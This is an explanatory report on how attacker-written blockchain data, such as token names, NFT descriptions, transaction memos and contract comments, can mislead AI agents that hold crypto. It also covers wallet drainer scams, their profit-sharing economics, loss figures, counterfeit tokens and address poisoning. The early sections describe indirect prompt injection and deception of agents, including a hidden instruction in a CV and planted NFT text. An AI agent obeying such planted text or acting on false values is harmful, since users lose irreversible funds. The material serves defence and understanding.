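# Attacker-written blockchain data as a threat to AI agents

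## What does an agent read from a blockchain, and who wrote it?

Some AI agents now manage cryptocurrency for their users. They check balances, compare prices and, in some designs, move funds without asking first. To do this, they read a public blockchain, a shared record to which anyone can add entries for a fee. Strangers therefore write some of what the agents read, and criminals already use such entries to steal from people. The newer concern is that attackers could also use them to mislead an AI agent with access to money, steer its actions or bypass its safeguards.

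### Blockchains, wallets and tokens

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions. Many computers hold identical copies of it, and no central authority runs it. The network groups transactions into blocks, links the blocks cryptographically so that nobody can alter an old one undetected, and agrees on the current state through a consensus procedure, as Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains. On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can read the ledger and submit transactions.

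An address is an identifier on the ledger, much like an account number. An ordinary address has a private key, which is a secret number, and using that key to authorise a transaction or a message is called signing. A wallet is the software that controls an address and authorises its transactions. The assets are entries on the ledger, not in the wallet, and the key gives authority over them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, describes this authority as a bearer asset. Anyone who has the key can move the assets, and no administrator can cancel the key the way a web company can cancel a password.

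A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. Programmers write contracts in a readable language, usually Solidity on Ethereum, and the chain stores the compiled form, called bytecode. Some wallets are smart contracts and can apply rules, such as a daily spending limit, before allowing a transaction.

Smart contracts also create most of the assets that people trade. A token is a unit of an asset whose balances a contract records. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) defines the interface that most Ethereum tokens share. Its functions report a balance, transfer units, and approve another address to withdraw units later, up to a set limit. Many wallet thieves try to get this approval. A non-fungible token (NFT) represents a single distinct item. Under Ethereum's *ERC-721 Non-Fungible Token Standard*, the contract's address and an ID number together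 identify that item, and the contract may also supply a link to a description and a picture.

A confirmed transfer normally cannot be reversed. According to Circle's *Blockchain confirmations*, a guide for developers who use the company's wallets, a transaction becomes harder to undo with each block added after the one that contains it, and is final after a set number of blocks. MetaMask, which makes a popular wallet, tells its customers that they can cancel a transaction only while it is pending. After that, they can only ask the recipient to return the money, which is of little use against a thief. Alqithami contrasts this with an ordinary web service such as a weather feed, where a mistake yields a wrong forecast and the program can request the data again.

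### Why a model can take data for an instruction

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and responds to input by producing text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are ordinary programs that let it look things up and act. The model writes a structured request, and the program carries it out and returns the result as text for the model to process.

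Indirect prompt injection enters through that returned text. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the attack through three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker writes into the outside source. If the model follows the planted words, someone with no authority over the agent has directed it without contacting it. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the everyday example of a recruiter using a model to score CVs, where one candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve the application.

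David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the visitor's entry as data, which the database will never execute. A language model doesn't separate commands from data. It predicts the next fragment of text from a single sequence that contains the developer's rules, the user's question and the stranger's sentence. Developers can label the outside material, scan for suspicious phrases, or train the model to give some parts of the sequence priority. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever solve the problem completely.

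The argument concerns what developers can guarantee. Only tests can show how often a given text manipulates a given model, but the argument explains why even a low failure rate is worrying once the agent can spend money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) similarly notes that content planted on the web can bias a browsing agent's answers, trigger unwanted actions and expose private information.

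### The fields that strangers control

The computers that run a blockchain confirm that each transaction carries a valid authorisation and that each contract's code ran as written. They don't check whether the accompanying text is true or whether it is addressed to an AI agent.

| Field | Who sets it | Can it change later? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token name and symbol | Author of the token's contract | If the contract's code allows it | Nobody; names need not be unique |
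| NFT description and image | Whoever controls the linked file | Yes, on an ordinary web server | Usually nobody |
| Comments in published source code | Whoever uploads the accepted version | An exact match ties them to the original files | A service compares the code; nobody vouches for the comments |
| Text inside bytecode | Author of the contract | No, though some contracts can switch to new code | Nobody |
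| Note on a transaction | Sender | No | Nobody |
| Assets in the wallet | Anyone who sends some | Yes, more can arrive at any time | The contract checks the sender's right to send |

Token names are the simplest case. In ERC-20, the name and symbol are optional text that the contract returns on request, and Vogelsteller and Buterin warn that other programs must not rely on their being present. No registry assigns them. ERC-721, Ethereum's NFT standard, notes that any contract can use the same name and symbol as another, and it does not cover how to recognise the well-known one. A carefully written program therefore identifies a token by its contract address, but people go by the name, and a model may do the same if it is given only the name.

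NFT descriptions have a further weakness because they are often stored off the blockchain. The contract supplies a link, which may lead to a file containing a name, a description and an image address. That file can be stored on the chain, or in a system where the link depends on the file's content. However, *ERC-2477* (Sedlak, Entriken and Radomski, 2020) reports that nearly all the existing projects it examined used ordinary web addresses, which don't guarantee that the content is correct or that it stays the same. Whoever controls the web server can rewrite the description after the NFT has been transferred, without leaving a trace on the ledger. *ERC-2477* proposed that contracts publish a digital fingerprint of the file so that readers could detect tampering, but the proposal has stagnated. A separate Ethereum standard, *ERC-4906*, lets a contract announce that its metadata has changed,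 so that outside services fetch it again. This keeps legitimate collections up to date but doesn't check whether the new text is honest.

Source code comments can appear next to the word "verified" even when the verification does not cover them. Comments are notes that programmers write for human readers, and the compiled program does not need them. To let people inspect a contract, its developer can upload the source code to a service such as Etherscan, a website for looking up Ethereum records. The service compiles the upload and compares the result with the bytecode on the chain. According to Sourcify, another such service, the looser kind of match means that the source does the same thing as the deployed program but may differ in its comments, spacing and variable names. Sourcify acknowledges in its documentation that someone can therefore insert misleading comments, and that whoever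 verifies a contract first supplies the version others see, whether or not that person wrote the contract.

A stricter match closes part of this gap. The Solidity compiler can append a fingerprint of the source files to the bytecode. If the fingerprint matches, the published files are identical to the originals, including the comments. Those comments can still be lies, as the Solidity team (2020) conceded in a post encouraging developers to write explanatory comments for users.

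Most contracts have no published source code. Etherscan's *Similar Match Bytecode* puts the number of contracts on Ethereum above 67 million, of which the site had verified about 1%. For the rest, a reviewer has the bytecode, which can also contain readable text, such as the error messages a contract returns when a call fails. The contract's author chooses that text, and it stays fixed once the contract is on the chain, unless the contract is upgradeable, meaning its owner can direct it to new code. Alqithami expects agents to interpret error messages and adjust their plans accordingly, and also lists transaction traces rendered as text among the places where an attacker can hide instructions.

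The sender of a transaction writes any note attached to it. Transfers on the Hedera network, for example, carry a plain-text memo meant for things like a reference number. In June 2025 the FBI warned in *Cyber Criminals Defraud Hedera Hashgraph Network Non-Custodial Wallet Users* that criminals were sending people unrequested tokens with a link to a phishing site in the memo. Ethereum's NFT standard similarly lets certain transfers include additional data "with no specified format".

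Other people can also add assets to a wallet without its owner's consent. An ERC-20 transfer involves the sender, the amount and the recipient's address, and the recipient doesn't have to agree to it. The NFT standard has a "safe" transfer function that checks whether the recipient is a smart contract and, if so, calls that contract, which can refuse the item. An ordinary address with a private key gets no such call, and a second transfer function skips the check for all recipients. Mass gifts of this kind, called airdrops, are a common marketing method, and the FBI notes that simply owning a wallet can be enough to receive one. A wallet's holdings therefore depend partly on what other people choose to send, which makes unrequested assets useful as bait.

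### From the chain to the model

Suppose a user asks an agent, "What is in my wallet?" The wallet holds some ether (Ethereum's own currency), a few hundred units of a dollar-pegged token, and one NFT that arrived last week from an unknown sender. The request is harmless, and the agent does not plan to move anything.

The model first writes a request to a balance tool. The tool can get the ether balance with a single lookup, but each token contract records its own balances, and the chain has no list of everything an address owns. The tool therefore queries an indexing service, a company or program that follows the chain and maintains a searchable copy. Both token standards require contracts to publish a record of every transfer, and the indexer uses these records to work out which tokens the address holds. It requests a name and symbol from each contract, and for the NFT it also follows the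 link and downloads the description.

Information about the data's origin is first lost at the indexer, which stores a balance calculated by a contract's code in the same record as a description that a stranger typed and kept on a private web server. The tool receives both as fields in one reply from the indexer.

The tool can lose more information when it prepares its answer. Contract addresses are long strings of characters that mean nothing to most users, so a designer has good reason to leave them out and report only names and amounts. Without the address, a counterfeit token looks exactly like the token whose name it copies. The tool may also leave out the NFT's sender, which is the only clue that the owner never asked for the item.

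Finally, the reply enters the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next words. The context already contains the developer's instructions and the user's question. The reply is usually labeled as output from the balance tool, which the developer chose and trusts. The label identifies the tool that delivered the text, but it may not show that the creator of an NFT wrote two sentences in the middle.

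Romandini and colleagues describe the software between agent and chain, including indexers and wallet connections, as a layer that shields the agent from the technical differences between blockchains. Few agents would work without this layer, but it also hides who wrote each piece of data. Designers could preserve that information. For agents that only report, Alqithami recommends answers that state which sources the agent queried and where those sources disagreed. But designers would have to carry the information through every step, because it is lost if any step omits it.

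### Reading, proposing and signing

The harm a misleading description can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do next. Alqithami groups the ways of connecting agents to blockchains into five patterns, ordered from least to most authority.

In the first, the agent only reads data to answer questions like the one above, and cannot submit transactions. Planted data cannot make it lose funds directly, but a user who believes a false answer may lose funds by submitting a transaction themselves. According to Alqithami, agents rarely remain read-only for long, because users who get advice soon want help carrying it out.

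In the second pattern, the agent turns a goal into a draft transaction, simulates it, shows a preview and leaves the signing to a person. Alqithami names look-alike token names and phishing contracts as specific dangers at this stage. The remaining safeguard depends on the person taking the time to read and understand the preview. This is weaker than it sounds, because previews can be long and technical and prices move while the person reads.

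Agents that can act without a person's approval of each transaction fall into the other three patterns:

- **Delegated execution.** The user gives the agent a limited credential, for example one that can spend up to 100 dollars a day at a few named contracts until a certain date. A smart contract enforces the limits, so they hold even if an attacker has complete control of the model. The weak spot is a limit that somebody drew too loosely, such as one that names the permitted contracts but forgets to restrict which of their functions the agent may call.
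- **Autonomous signing.** The agent can have transactions signed at any hour with nobody approving them one by one. Well-built systems keep the key in a separate signing service with its own checks, and Alqithami advises designers to assume that some component will fail.
- **Multi-agent workflows.** One agent proposes, others verify and another executes, so that no single agent can move money alone. Alqithami treats collusion as the main risk.

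The multi-agent pattern may not protect against planted data, because three verifiers that consult the same indexer will all receive the same false name and can agree on it without colluding. Alqithami discusses shared data sources as a cause of correlated failure, but as a risk to markets in general.

Romandini and colleagues instead divide agents by what the user provides: a question, an explicit command, or a goal to pursue over time. The two schemes overlap, but Alqithami's, which divides agents by who authorises the transaction, is more useful for estimating losses. Neither survey measures how often each kind of agent loses money, and Alqithami's, published in January 2026, noted that incident data specific to agents was still scarce.

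### Instructing, deceiving and changing permissions

Attacker-written data on a blockchain can do harm in three separate ways. The term "prompt injection" is too broad to distinguish them, because it is now commonly used for anything that goes wrong when an agent encounters hostile content.

An attacker can write a command into a description, and the model may follow it as though it came from the user. This is indirect prompt injection in the strict sense, and Alqithami lists token metadata among its possible carriers.

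Attacker-written text can deceive the model with false information, without containing a command. For example, a user asks the agent to buy a certain token, and the agent buys a counterfeit with the same name. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a secure design for agents, describes the general form of this attack, in which every step follows the user's plan but an attacker has supplied one of the values, such as the account that receives a payment. A filter that searches for suspicious commands will not catch this. To check whether the value is correct, the agent needs a second source or a trusted list. People fall for the same trick, which suggests that much of what investigators know about fraud against humans should apply here too.

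Attacker-written data can also change what connected software permits, even if the model never reads it. Sedlak and colleagues observed in 2020 that many applications use tokens to provide access to things outside the blockchain. A program can similarly check a wallet for a particular token before it enables a feature. If anyone can send that token, anyone can switch the feature on, and the wallet's owner may not notice. Alqithami's survey has a class for attacks on an agent's rules and limits, with misconfigured allowlists and faulty policy software as examples. Sending a token to the agent's wallet is a less obvious way to change those limits. An NFT sent this way figured in the 2026 theft from the wallet of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

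## How do wallet drainers get people to sign away their assets?

Thieves were emptying cryptocurrency wallets before many AI agents held money, and the wallet drainer is one of their main tools. The Security Alliance (SEAL, 2025), a group that tracks these thefts, describes a drainer as malicious code on a phishing website that tricks visitors into giving up control of their assets. Some drainers ask for the seed phrase, the list of words from which a wallet can rebuild its private keys. Others get the victim to sign something without revealing the keys, and the blockchain then carries out what the signature permits.

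In a typical case described in *Phishing Tactics Are Evolving* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2025), scammers advertise free tokens to draw a victim to a copy of a real project's website, where the victim connects a wallet and signs the site's request. Connecting only reveals the wallet's address and lets the site send requests; the signature causes the loss. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the thief exploits the victim's misunderstanding of what they are authorising, not a flaw in the cryptography. The resulting transaction therefore looks like the owner's ordinary activity.

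### What each signature permits

Drainers ask for five main kinds of authorisation, all of which also have legitimate uses.

| Request | What it permits | What the wallet typically shows | How the owner can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | One immediate payment | Amount, recipient, often a function name | No way to undo it |
| Token approval | Another address can withdraw one kind of token, up to a limit | Token, the other address, limit | Set the limit to zero |
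| NFT collection approval | Another address can move every item the owner has in one collection | Collection, the other address | Withdraw the approval |
| Permit | The same as a token approval, given by a signed message | The other address, amount, expiry date; no fee | Let it expire or cancel it; once used, set the limit to zero |
| EIP-7702 delegation | A contract's code acts as the account | A few numbers, including the contract's address | Sign a new delegation that clears the old one |

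A transfer moves assets as soon as the network confirms it. Before the user signs, the wallet displays the name of the function that the transaction calls. Like a token's name, this text comes from a stranger, the contract's author, but appears on a screen the user trusts. Bowen He and colleagues report that scammers use this to deceive people. BlockSec's *Inside Ethereum's Shadow Economy* (2025), a security company's summary of another study with He as first author, gives "claim" and "mint" as examples of functions that take the victim's ether. Someone who expects free tokens reads "claim" and overlooks that they are sending ether.

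A token approval gives another account permission to take a user's tokens, but moves nothing by itself. Exchanges that run as smart contracts need this permission to collect the token a customer is selling, and many ask for an unlimited amount so that the customer doesn't have to pay for a new approval with every trade. Regular users see such requests often. In a study of phishing transactions on Ethereum, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that phishing accounted for about 5% of approvals. If a wallet warned about every approval, about 95% of its warnings would be false alarms, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

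Approving a whole NFT collection is a broader grant. Ethereum's NFT standard lets an owner authorize another address to transfer everything the owner holds in one contract, so that a marketplace can deliver whichever item sells. The approval sets no price or maximum number of items, and it covers items from that collection that the owner acquires later. Some NFTs represent financial holdings. Scam Sniffer, a company that tracks phishing thefts, lists a July 2025 case in which a victim lost $1.23 million this way. The stolen NFTs represented deposits on the exchange Uniswap.

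A permit is harder to recognise because the owner signs a message instead of sending a transaction. In a theft, the thief then submits the message to the token's contract and pays the fee. When the owner signs, the wallet shows no fee and nothing appears in the owner's transaction history. Many websites also use signed messages for logins, so people are used to signing them without expecting money to move. In Chen and colleagues' data, phishing accounted for 46% of permits, so a warning on every permit would be right almost half the time. The largest drainer theft of 2025, in which one victim lost 6.5 million dollars in September, also involved permits.

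Most recently, drainers have targeted control of the account itself. EIP-7702, which came to Ethereum in 2025 with the Pectra upgrade, lets an ordinary address use a smart contract's code, for example to combine several steps in one transaction. The owner signs an authorisation that names a contract, and the network then runs that contract's code whenever anyone calls the address. If the contract belongs to a thief, it can send away the address's ether, tokens and NFTs without another signature from the owner.

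In controlled experiments, Qi and colleagues found that the theft could begin with a call from the attacker, an ordinary transaction by the victim, or an automatic call from another contract. The delegation lasts until the owner revokes or replaces it, even if the rest of the transaction that carried it fails. A victim who sees an error message may therefore wrongly assume that nothing happened. Some authorisations are valid on several blockchains.

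The authorisation a victim signs consists of a chain number, a contract address and a counter, so it doesn't describe what the contract will do. The phishing site supplies its own explanation. According to the *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) by the security company Beosin, victims see pop-ups labelled "signature verification", "wallet upgrade" or "eligibility confirmation". "Wallet upgrade" is especially misleading because it resembles the legitimate purpose of EIP-7702.

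Qi and colleagues also measured how people use delegation, analysing more than 150,000 events involving about 26,000 addresses. A few families of contracts linked to crime dominated the sample. The same paper reports two to three million delegations a day on major blockchains, so the sample doesn't show that most delegations are criminal. Scam Sniffer's list of 2025 thefts above a million dollars includes two that used EIP-7702, both in August, with combined losses of $2.54 million.

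A much larger theft, though not consumer phishing, shows how much a victim can lose through a delegation. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, one blogger's reading of the ledger, traces the October 2026 theft from the exchange Binance to signed delegations that put one of its wallets under the control of the attackers' code. Four minutes later, a single call removed about 167,000 ether and $1.6 billion in USDT, a dollar-pegged token.

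### An unlimited approval, worked through

Suppose a wallet holds 5,000 dollars in a stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. The wallet's owner visits a fake website and signs an unlimited approval for that stablecoin. The balance is still 5,000 dollars, and the owner has paid only a small network fee, but the token's contract now allows the thief's address to withdraw any amount.

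On Tuesday the thief withdraws all 5,000 dollars. The owner doesn't see another request, because the contract checks only whether the approval exists and covers the amount. On Friday a customer pays the owner 2,000 dollars in the same stablecoin, and the thief can take that too because the approval is still in force.

At any moment, the thief can withdraw up to the wallet's balance of that token or what remains of the approved limit, whichever is smaller. If the approval is unlimited, only the balance limits the withdrawal. If the owner had approved 100 dollars instead, the thief could have taken no more than that.

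To revoke an approval, the owner sends another transaction that sets the limit to zero. If they do this on Monday evening and the network confirms it before the thief acts, they lose nothing. Revoking on Wednesday doesn't bring back the 5,000 dollars, but it saves Friday's 2,000. Disconnecting the wallet from the website doesn't revoke the approval, because the approval is stored in the token's contract.

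The same transaction would not cancel a permit that the owner had signed but the thief had not yet submitted, because submitting the permit sets a new limit. It would also leave an EIP-7702 delegation in place, since the delegation doesn't depend on token approvals. An owner who has signed several requests on a phishing site may therefore need to undo several permissions, and the transaction history may not list all of them.

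Chen and colleagues found that only about 26% of victims revoked the permission. A study by He and colleagues reports that many accounts lost money repeatedly, either because the owner left a permission in place or because the owner signed another phishing transaction. Beosin describes drainers that withdraw funds in stages, and in those cases revoking the permission after the first loss could still save part of the money.

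A check that only looks for money leaving the wallet would find nothing wrong on Monday. A person glancing at the balance would miss the problem, and so would software that limits an AI agent's spending but counts an approval as a payment of zero.

### Operators and affiliates

Most people who run drainer scams use software written by someone else. Operators develop the kit and maintain the systems behind it, while affiliates set up phishing sites and bring in victims. When a theft succeeds, a smart contract divides the proceeds automatically. SEAL puts the average split at 20% for operators and 80% for affiliates, though it varies with how much an affiliate earns. BlockSec's earlier guide, *Understanding Profit Sharing in the Inferno Drainer* (2024), lists the operator's usual cut as 20% or 30%.

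Investigators can also trace these automatic payments. In the study that BlockSec summarises, researchers at Zhejiang University and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence began with known phishing addresses and followed the profit-sharing payments to find more contracts, operators and affiliates. They traced 135 million dollars stolen from 76,582 victims between March 2023 and April 2025. The 56 operator accounts they identified received 23.1 million dollars, an average of about 410,000 each, and the 6,087 affiliate accounts received 111.9 million, an average of about 18,000 each. One person may control several accounts, so individual earnings are unknown.

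Three services took nearly 94% of the money in that study: Inferno Drainer with 59.0 million dollars, Angel Drainer with 53.1 million and Pink Drainer with 14.7 million. Inferno ranked its affiliates by earnings and gave the top earners more support, and both Inferno and Angel gave affiliates a dashboard to track their income. Newer services compete for affiliates too. SEAL found that Eleven Drainer had given its top affiliate a BMW and published an interview with the winner, who said his first profit had been 200 dollars.

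Affiliates find victims where cryptocurrency users already look for information. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported, citing the security company Group-IB, that Inferno's customers built sites posing as official token projects and promoted them on X and Discord. MS Drainer's users bought Google and X advertisements that led to copies of popular services. Gulf News' *Scammers use Google, X ads to steal $59m in crypto*, citing Scam Sniffer's research, put the losses at about 59 million dollars from 63,210 victims over nine months of 2023. In September 2025, SEAL watched one attacker post 30,181 messages in less than a week on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most claimed to come from a well-known fundraising programme, and the links led to sites running Inferno.

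Affiliates also benefit from acting quickly. Beosin reports that experienced gangs can publish a copy of a project's website within 30 minutes of a major announcement, when many people expect to have something to claim. Their designers use AI to produce the pages, while other members buy advertising or launder the proceeds.

Drainer services have not always stopped after announcing that they would close. Inferno said in late 2023 that it was shutting down, but researchers at the security company Check Point later found that it had kept operating and had stolen at least $9 million from more than 30,000 wallets in six months. In October 2025, SEAL still described Inferno as the most active drainer it had recently observed. Pink Drainer also announced its retirement, according to Protos' *Pink Drainer ‘steps back from the grind’ after stealing $75M from victims*.

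Grant (2026) notes in *Phishing-as-a-Service* that people online often refer to indictments over Inferno and Pink. US federal records available up to July 2026 show no indictments of the anonymous core developers of either service.

Blocking known addresses has limited value against such a business. He et al. found that 96.2% of phishing contracts were active for less than a day, and that scammers sometimes used a contract for only one theft so that nobody had time to label it. One group had deployed 85.7% of the phishing contracts in the study. In the profit-sharing study, public trackers such as Etherscan had flagged only 10.8% of the addresses involved. The absence of a warning therefore gives a wallet or an agent very little evidence that an address is safe.

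### How much do drainers steal?

Scam Sniffer publishes the longest run of annual figures on wallet drainers. It counts thefts by drainer websites on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, values the assets at the time of the theft, and excludes hacks of exchanges or of faulty contracts. It recorded losses of $295 million in 2023, $494 million in 2024 and $83.85 million in 2025. The number of victims fell less sharply, from about 332,000 in 2024 to 106,106 in 2025. Scam Sniffer regards its totals as a lower bound because it can only count activity it can trace.

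A decline in very large thefts explains part of the fall. Scam Sniffer reported a single loss of $55.48 million in 2024, more than eight times the largest in 2025. Thefts of at least $1 million dropped from 30 in 2024 to 11 in 2025. Those 11 accounted for 27% of the money stolen in 2025, and without them the average loss was about $570 per victim. He et al. similarly found that 89.9% of victim accounts lost less than $1,000.

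Scam Sniffer links phishing losses to market activity, since more people sign transactions when prices rise. This fits the timing of losses within 2025, which peaked during a strong rally in the third quarter. It explains the drop from 2024 less well, because the 2025 total was only about a sixth of the 2024 total despite that rally. Scam Sniffer also suggests that some thieves have switched to methods its count excludes, such as stealing private keys. If so, part of the drop reflects a change in method rather than a fall in theft.

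Academic studies have counted other parts of the problem. In one, He and colleagues started with 790 reported phishing contracts, looked for similar functions in other contracts' bytecode, and ran trial transactions to see whether those contracts would take a user's assets. They found 37,654 phishing contracts this way. Chen and colleagues searched for a wider range of deceptive contract calls over 300 days. *SolPhishHunter* (2025) found far smaller losses on Solana, a blockchain with a different design.

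| Source | What it counts | Period | Losses in dollars | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam Sniffer | Drainer websites, Ethereum and compatible chains | 2025 | 83.85 million | 106,106 victims |
| Scam Sniffer | The same | 2024 | 494 million | 332,000 victims |
| He and colleagues | Phishing contracts on Ethereum | December 2022 to January 2025 | 190.7 million | 171,984 victim accounts |
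| BlockSec | Ethereum thefts with traceable profit-sharing | March 2023 to April 2025 | 135 million | 76,582 victims |
| Chen and colleagues | Deceptive contract calls on Ethereum | 300 days | 341.9 million | 130,637 transactions |
| *SolPhishHunter* | Phishing transactions on Solana | Study sample | 1.07 million | 8,058 transactions |

Adding these figures together would count some thefts twice. The differences between them don't necessarily mean that they conflict. Scam Sniffer recorded 789 million dollars over 2023 and 2024, about four times what He and colleagues attribute to phishing contracts in nearly the same period. But He and colleagues looked at one blockchain and excluded thefts in which the victim sent or approved tokens directly to a scammer's ordinary address.

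The totals for individual services vary even more. Protos gives 75 million dollars for Pink Drainer, five times the amount in the profit-sharing study. That study included only Ethereum thefts that could be linked through payments, which may explain much of the gap. The study's total of 135 million dollars is therefore better read as a minimum for the drainer business than as an estimate of its full size.

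Victim counts are also imprecise. Some researchers count addresses, so a person with three wallets can appear as three victims. Chen et al. and *SolPhishHunter* count transactions instead, and one victim may sign several.

Figures for 2026 so far come mostly from reports on cryptocurrency crime in general. Beosin counted 187 incidents and 1.39 billion dollars in losses in the first half of the year, while CertiK (2026), another security company, counted 344 incidents and 1.32 billion dollars. The totals are close despite the different incident counts because a few large thefts account for most of the losses. Beosin's ten largest make up 84% of its total. Beosin also excludes minor phishing losses, the category most drainer victims fall into. Neither total measures drainer theft in 2026, and Scam Sniffer's figure for 2025 remains the latest full-year count.

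## How are unrequested tokens, NFTs and small transfers used as bait?

Thieves can use advertising to bring victims to a wallet drainer, but they can also send tokens, NFTs or small transfers straight to a person's wallet. The bait then appears next to the owner's real money. Some of it leads to a phishing site that requests a signature. Other bait needs no website, because the owner sends money to the thief by mistake.

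### Why a wallet cannot turn an asset away

The owner of an ordinary address can't refuse an incoming token, because the token's contract records the transfer without needing the recipient's approval. The owner can hide the token from view, but more can still arrive.

Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, explain that sending zero tokens changes no balance but still creates an entry in the recipient's transaction history. Whoever writes a token's contract also decides what it reports, so a dishonest writer can make it report a payment from somebody who never made one. Strangers can therefore add to the two screens a wallet owner consults most, the list of holdings and the list of past transactions.

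### Messages sent as gifts

The simplest bait is a token that serves as an advertisement, with a slogan or web address as its name. Owners who are deceived believe the message comes from the wallet company or from the organisation named in the token.

In March 2026, tokens bearing the FBI's name arrived in wallets on the Tron blockchain. According to Digital Watch's *FBI warns of fake tokens targeting Tron wallets*, the scam told recipients that their wallets were "under investigation" and threatened to block their assets unless they completed an online anti-money-laundering form, which was a phishing page that collected personal information. The Block's *FBI warns of fake tokens impersonating agency on the Tron network* (2026) reports that the FBI's New York office posted a warning on X on 19 March. By then at least 728 wallets held the token, some of them with more than a million dollars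 in USDT, though this count doesn't measure how many people filled in the form. Crypto News Australia's *Fake “FBI” Tokens Target Tron Users in New Crypto Scam* dates the token's creation to about eight days before the warning.

An NFT can include a picture and a longer text. *SoK: On the Security of Non-Fungible Tokens* (2023), a survey of attacks on NFTs and their owners, compares the mass distribution of such NFTs to spam email. Their descriptions urge people to follow a link, typically to claim a reward. Victims mistakenly think they need to claim a gift that is already in their wallet. In the Hedera scam that the FBI described in 2025, the linked sites often asked for login details and the seed phrase.

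*With Trail to Follow* (Yang, Liu and Wu, 2023) measured NFT phishing on Ethereum up to October 2022. The 469 phishing accounts it collected had stolen 19,514 NFTs, for a profit of about 18.57 million dollars, or roughly 950 dollars per NFT. The study combines four patterns of NFT phishing, so it doesn't show how much of the money came from gifted NFTs. Some of the best-known thefts involved no gift. In one case described in the survey of NFT security, hackers took over the Discord channel of the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a famous collection, and used links posted there to steal NFTs worth about 360,000 dollars.

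### Counterfeit tokens

A counterfeit token copies the name or symbol of a well-known one and can fool people who read the name without checking the contract's address. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking Counterfeit Cryptocurrency End-to-end*, distinguish exact copies from tokens that add something to a familiar name so that buyers take them for a new version from the same team. They searched for imitations of the 100 most popular tokens and found 2,117 counterfeits, which had cost more than 7,000 victims over 17 million dollars. Some victims had received the fakes as gifts, and others had bought them hoping to resell at a higher price.

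Later counts are much larger. *Trade or Trick?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared tokens on the exchange Uniswap with a list of 2,397 official ones and found 4,017 fakes with identical names or symbols. It then extended the search with machine learning and classed about half of Uniswap's tokens as scams. *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (2022) examined tokens whose creators had taken the buyers' money and disappeared. Among them were 1,781 clones of existing cryptocurrencies on Ethereum and 22,002 on BNB Smart Chain, a similar blockchain with much lower fees. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted 55,064 fakes of 100 genuine tokens on Ethereum, nearly a quarter of them imitating USDT.

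The four studies defined counterfeit tokens differently, so their counts don't form a trend. Dau and colleagues, for example, included some tokens whose symbol differs from the real one by a single character. But all four studies indicate that searching for a popular token by name can match hundreds or thousands of contracts, only one of which is genuine.

### Tokens that nobody can sell

Some tokens work as bait because of their apparent price. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (2023) defines a "trapdoor" token as one whose contract lets investors buy it but prevents them from getting the expected profit back out. Buyers pay in ether or another valuable asset, which collects in a shared pool on the exchange. They can't sell the token, and its creator later withdraws the contents of the pool. The researchers inspected 2,723 suspicious Uniswap tokens by hand and confirmed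 that 1,859 were trapdoors.

The buyer mistakes a displayed price for proof that somebody will pay it. Suppose a wallet contains 10,000 units of an unfamiliar token that last traded at 30 cents. An app that multiplies the two numbers values the holding at 3,000 dollars. If the token's creator controlled both sides of that last trade and nobody else can sell, the holding is worth nothing.

*Why Trick Me* (2023) documents such staged trading on Uniswap, where scammers traded with themselves to attract buyers. Some tokens began blocking sales only at a set time or after enough people had bought, so a successful test sale doesn't guarantee that a later one will work. The exchange offers little protection, because decentralised exchanges of this type let anyone list a token without review.

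### Dust that traces owners

Dust is an amount too small to be worth spending. Attackers first used it as bait to learn which addresses belong to the same person. A Bitcoin wallet can hold many incoming payments and combine several of them to make one outgoing payment. If someone sends dust to two addresses and later sees a single payment that spends both amounts, they can infer that the same person controls both addresses. Owners expose themselves by spending the dust together with other money, which wallet software may do automatically. The immediate loss is privacy, but a thief who knows which addresses belong together can also pick out wealthy targets and write more convincing phishing messages.

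In August 2019, analysts at Binance noticed dust arriving at addresses across the Litecoin network. The analytics company Glassnode estimated that 294,582 addresses had received it. The sender reportedly ran a mining pool and wanted to advertise it. In *Is Bitcoin gathering dust?* (2023), Loporchio, Bernasconi and colleagues found that most Bitcoin dust came from betting services, although the smaller share they identified as attacks had a disproportionate effect on owners' anonymity.

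Ethereum keeps one running balance per address, so an observer can't use dust to link addresses in quite this way. Tiny transfers are still very common on Ethereum, and many have another purpose.

### Address poisoning

Ethereum addresses have 40 characters after the "0x", and few people can remember one. Many people who pay someone a second time copy the address from their transaction history. In address poisoning, an attacker adds an entry to that history with an address that resembles the real one, and waits for the victim to copy it.

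The attack works because most wallets shorten addresses. In an invented example, a shop owner pays a supplier, and a few minutes later an entry from a stranger appears in the owner's transaction history.

| | Supplier | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened display | 0x7c4e…2f9b | 0x7c4e…2f9b |
| Full address | 0x7c4e91d2b8a05f36e17d4c92a8b350f6d1e72f9b | 0x7c4e0ab36f58c2d94417e5a1903b7dc182f42f9b |

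The shortened display omits the 32 middle characters, all of which differ. The shop owner sees two entries that seem to involve the same supplier and may copy the address from the newer one next month. Checking a few more characters isn't reliable. *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the largest measurement of the practice, found look-alikes that shared 20 of their 40 characters with the address they imitated.

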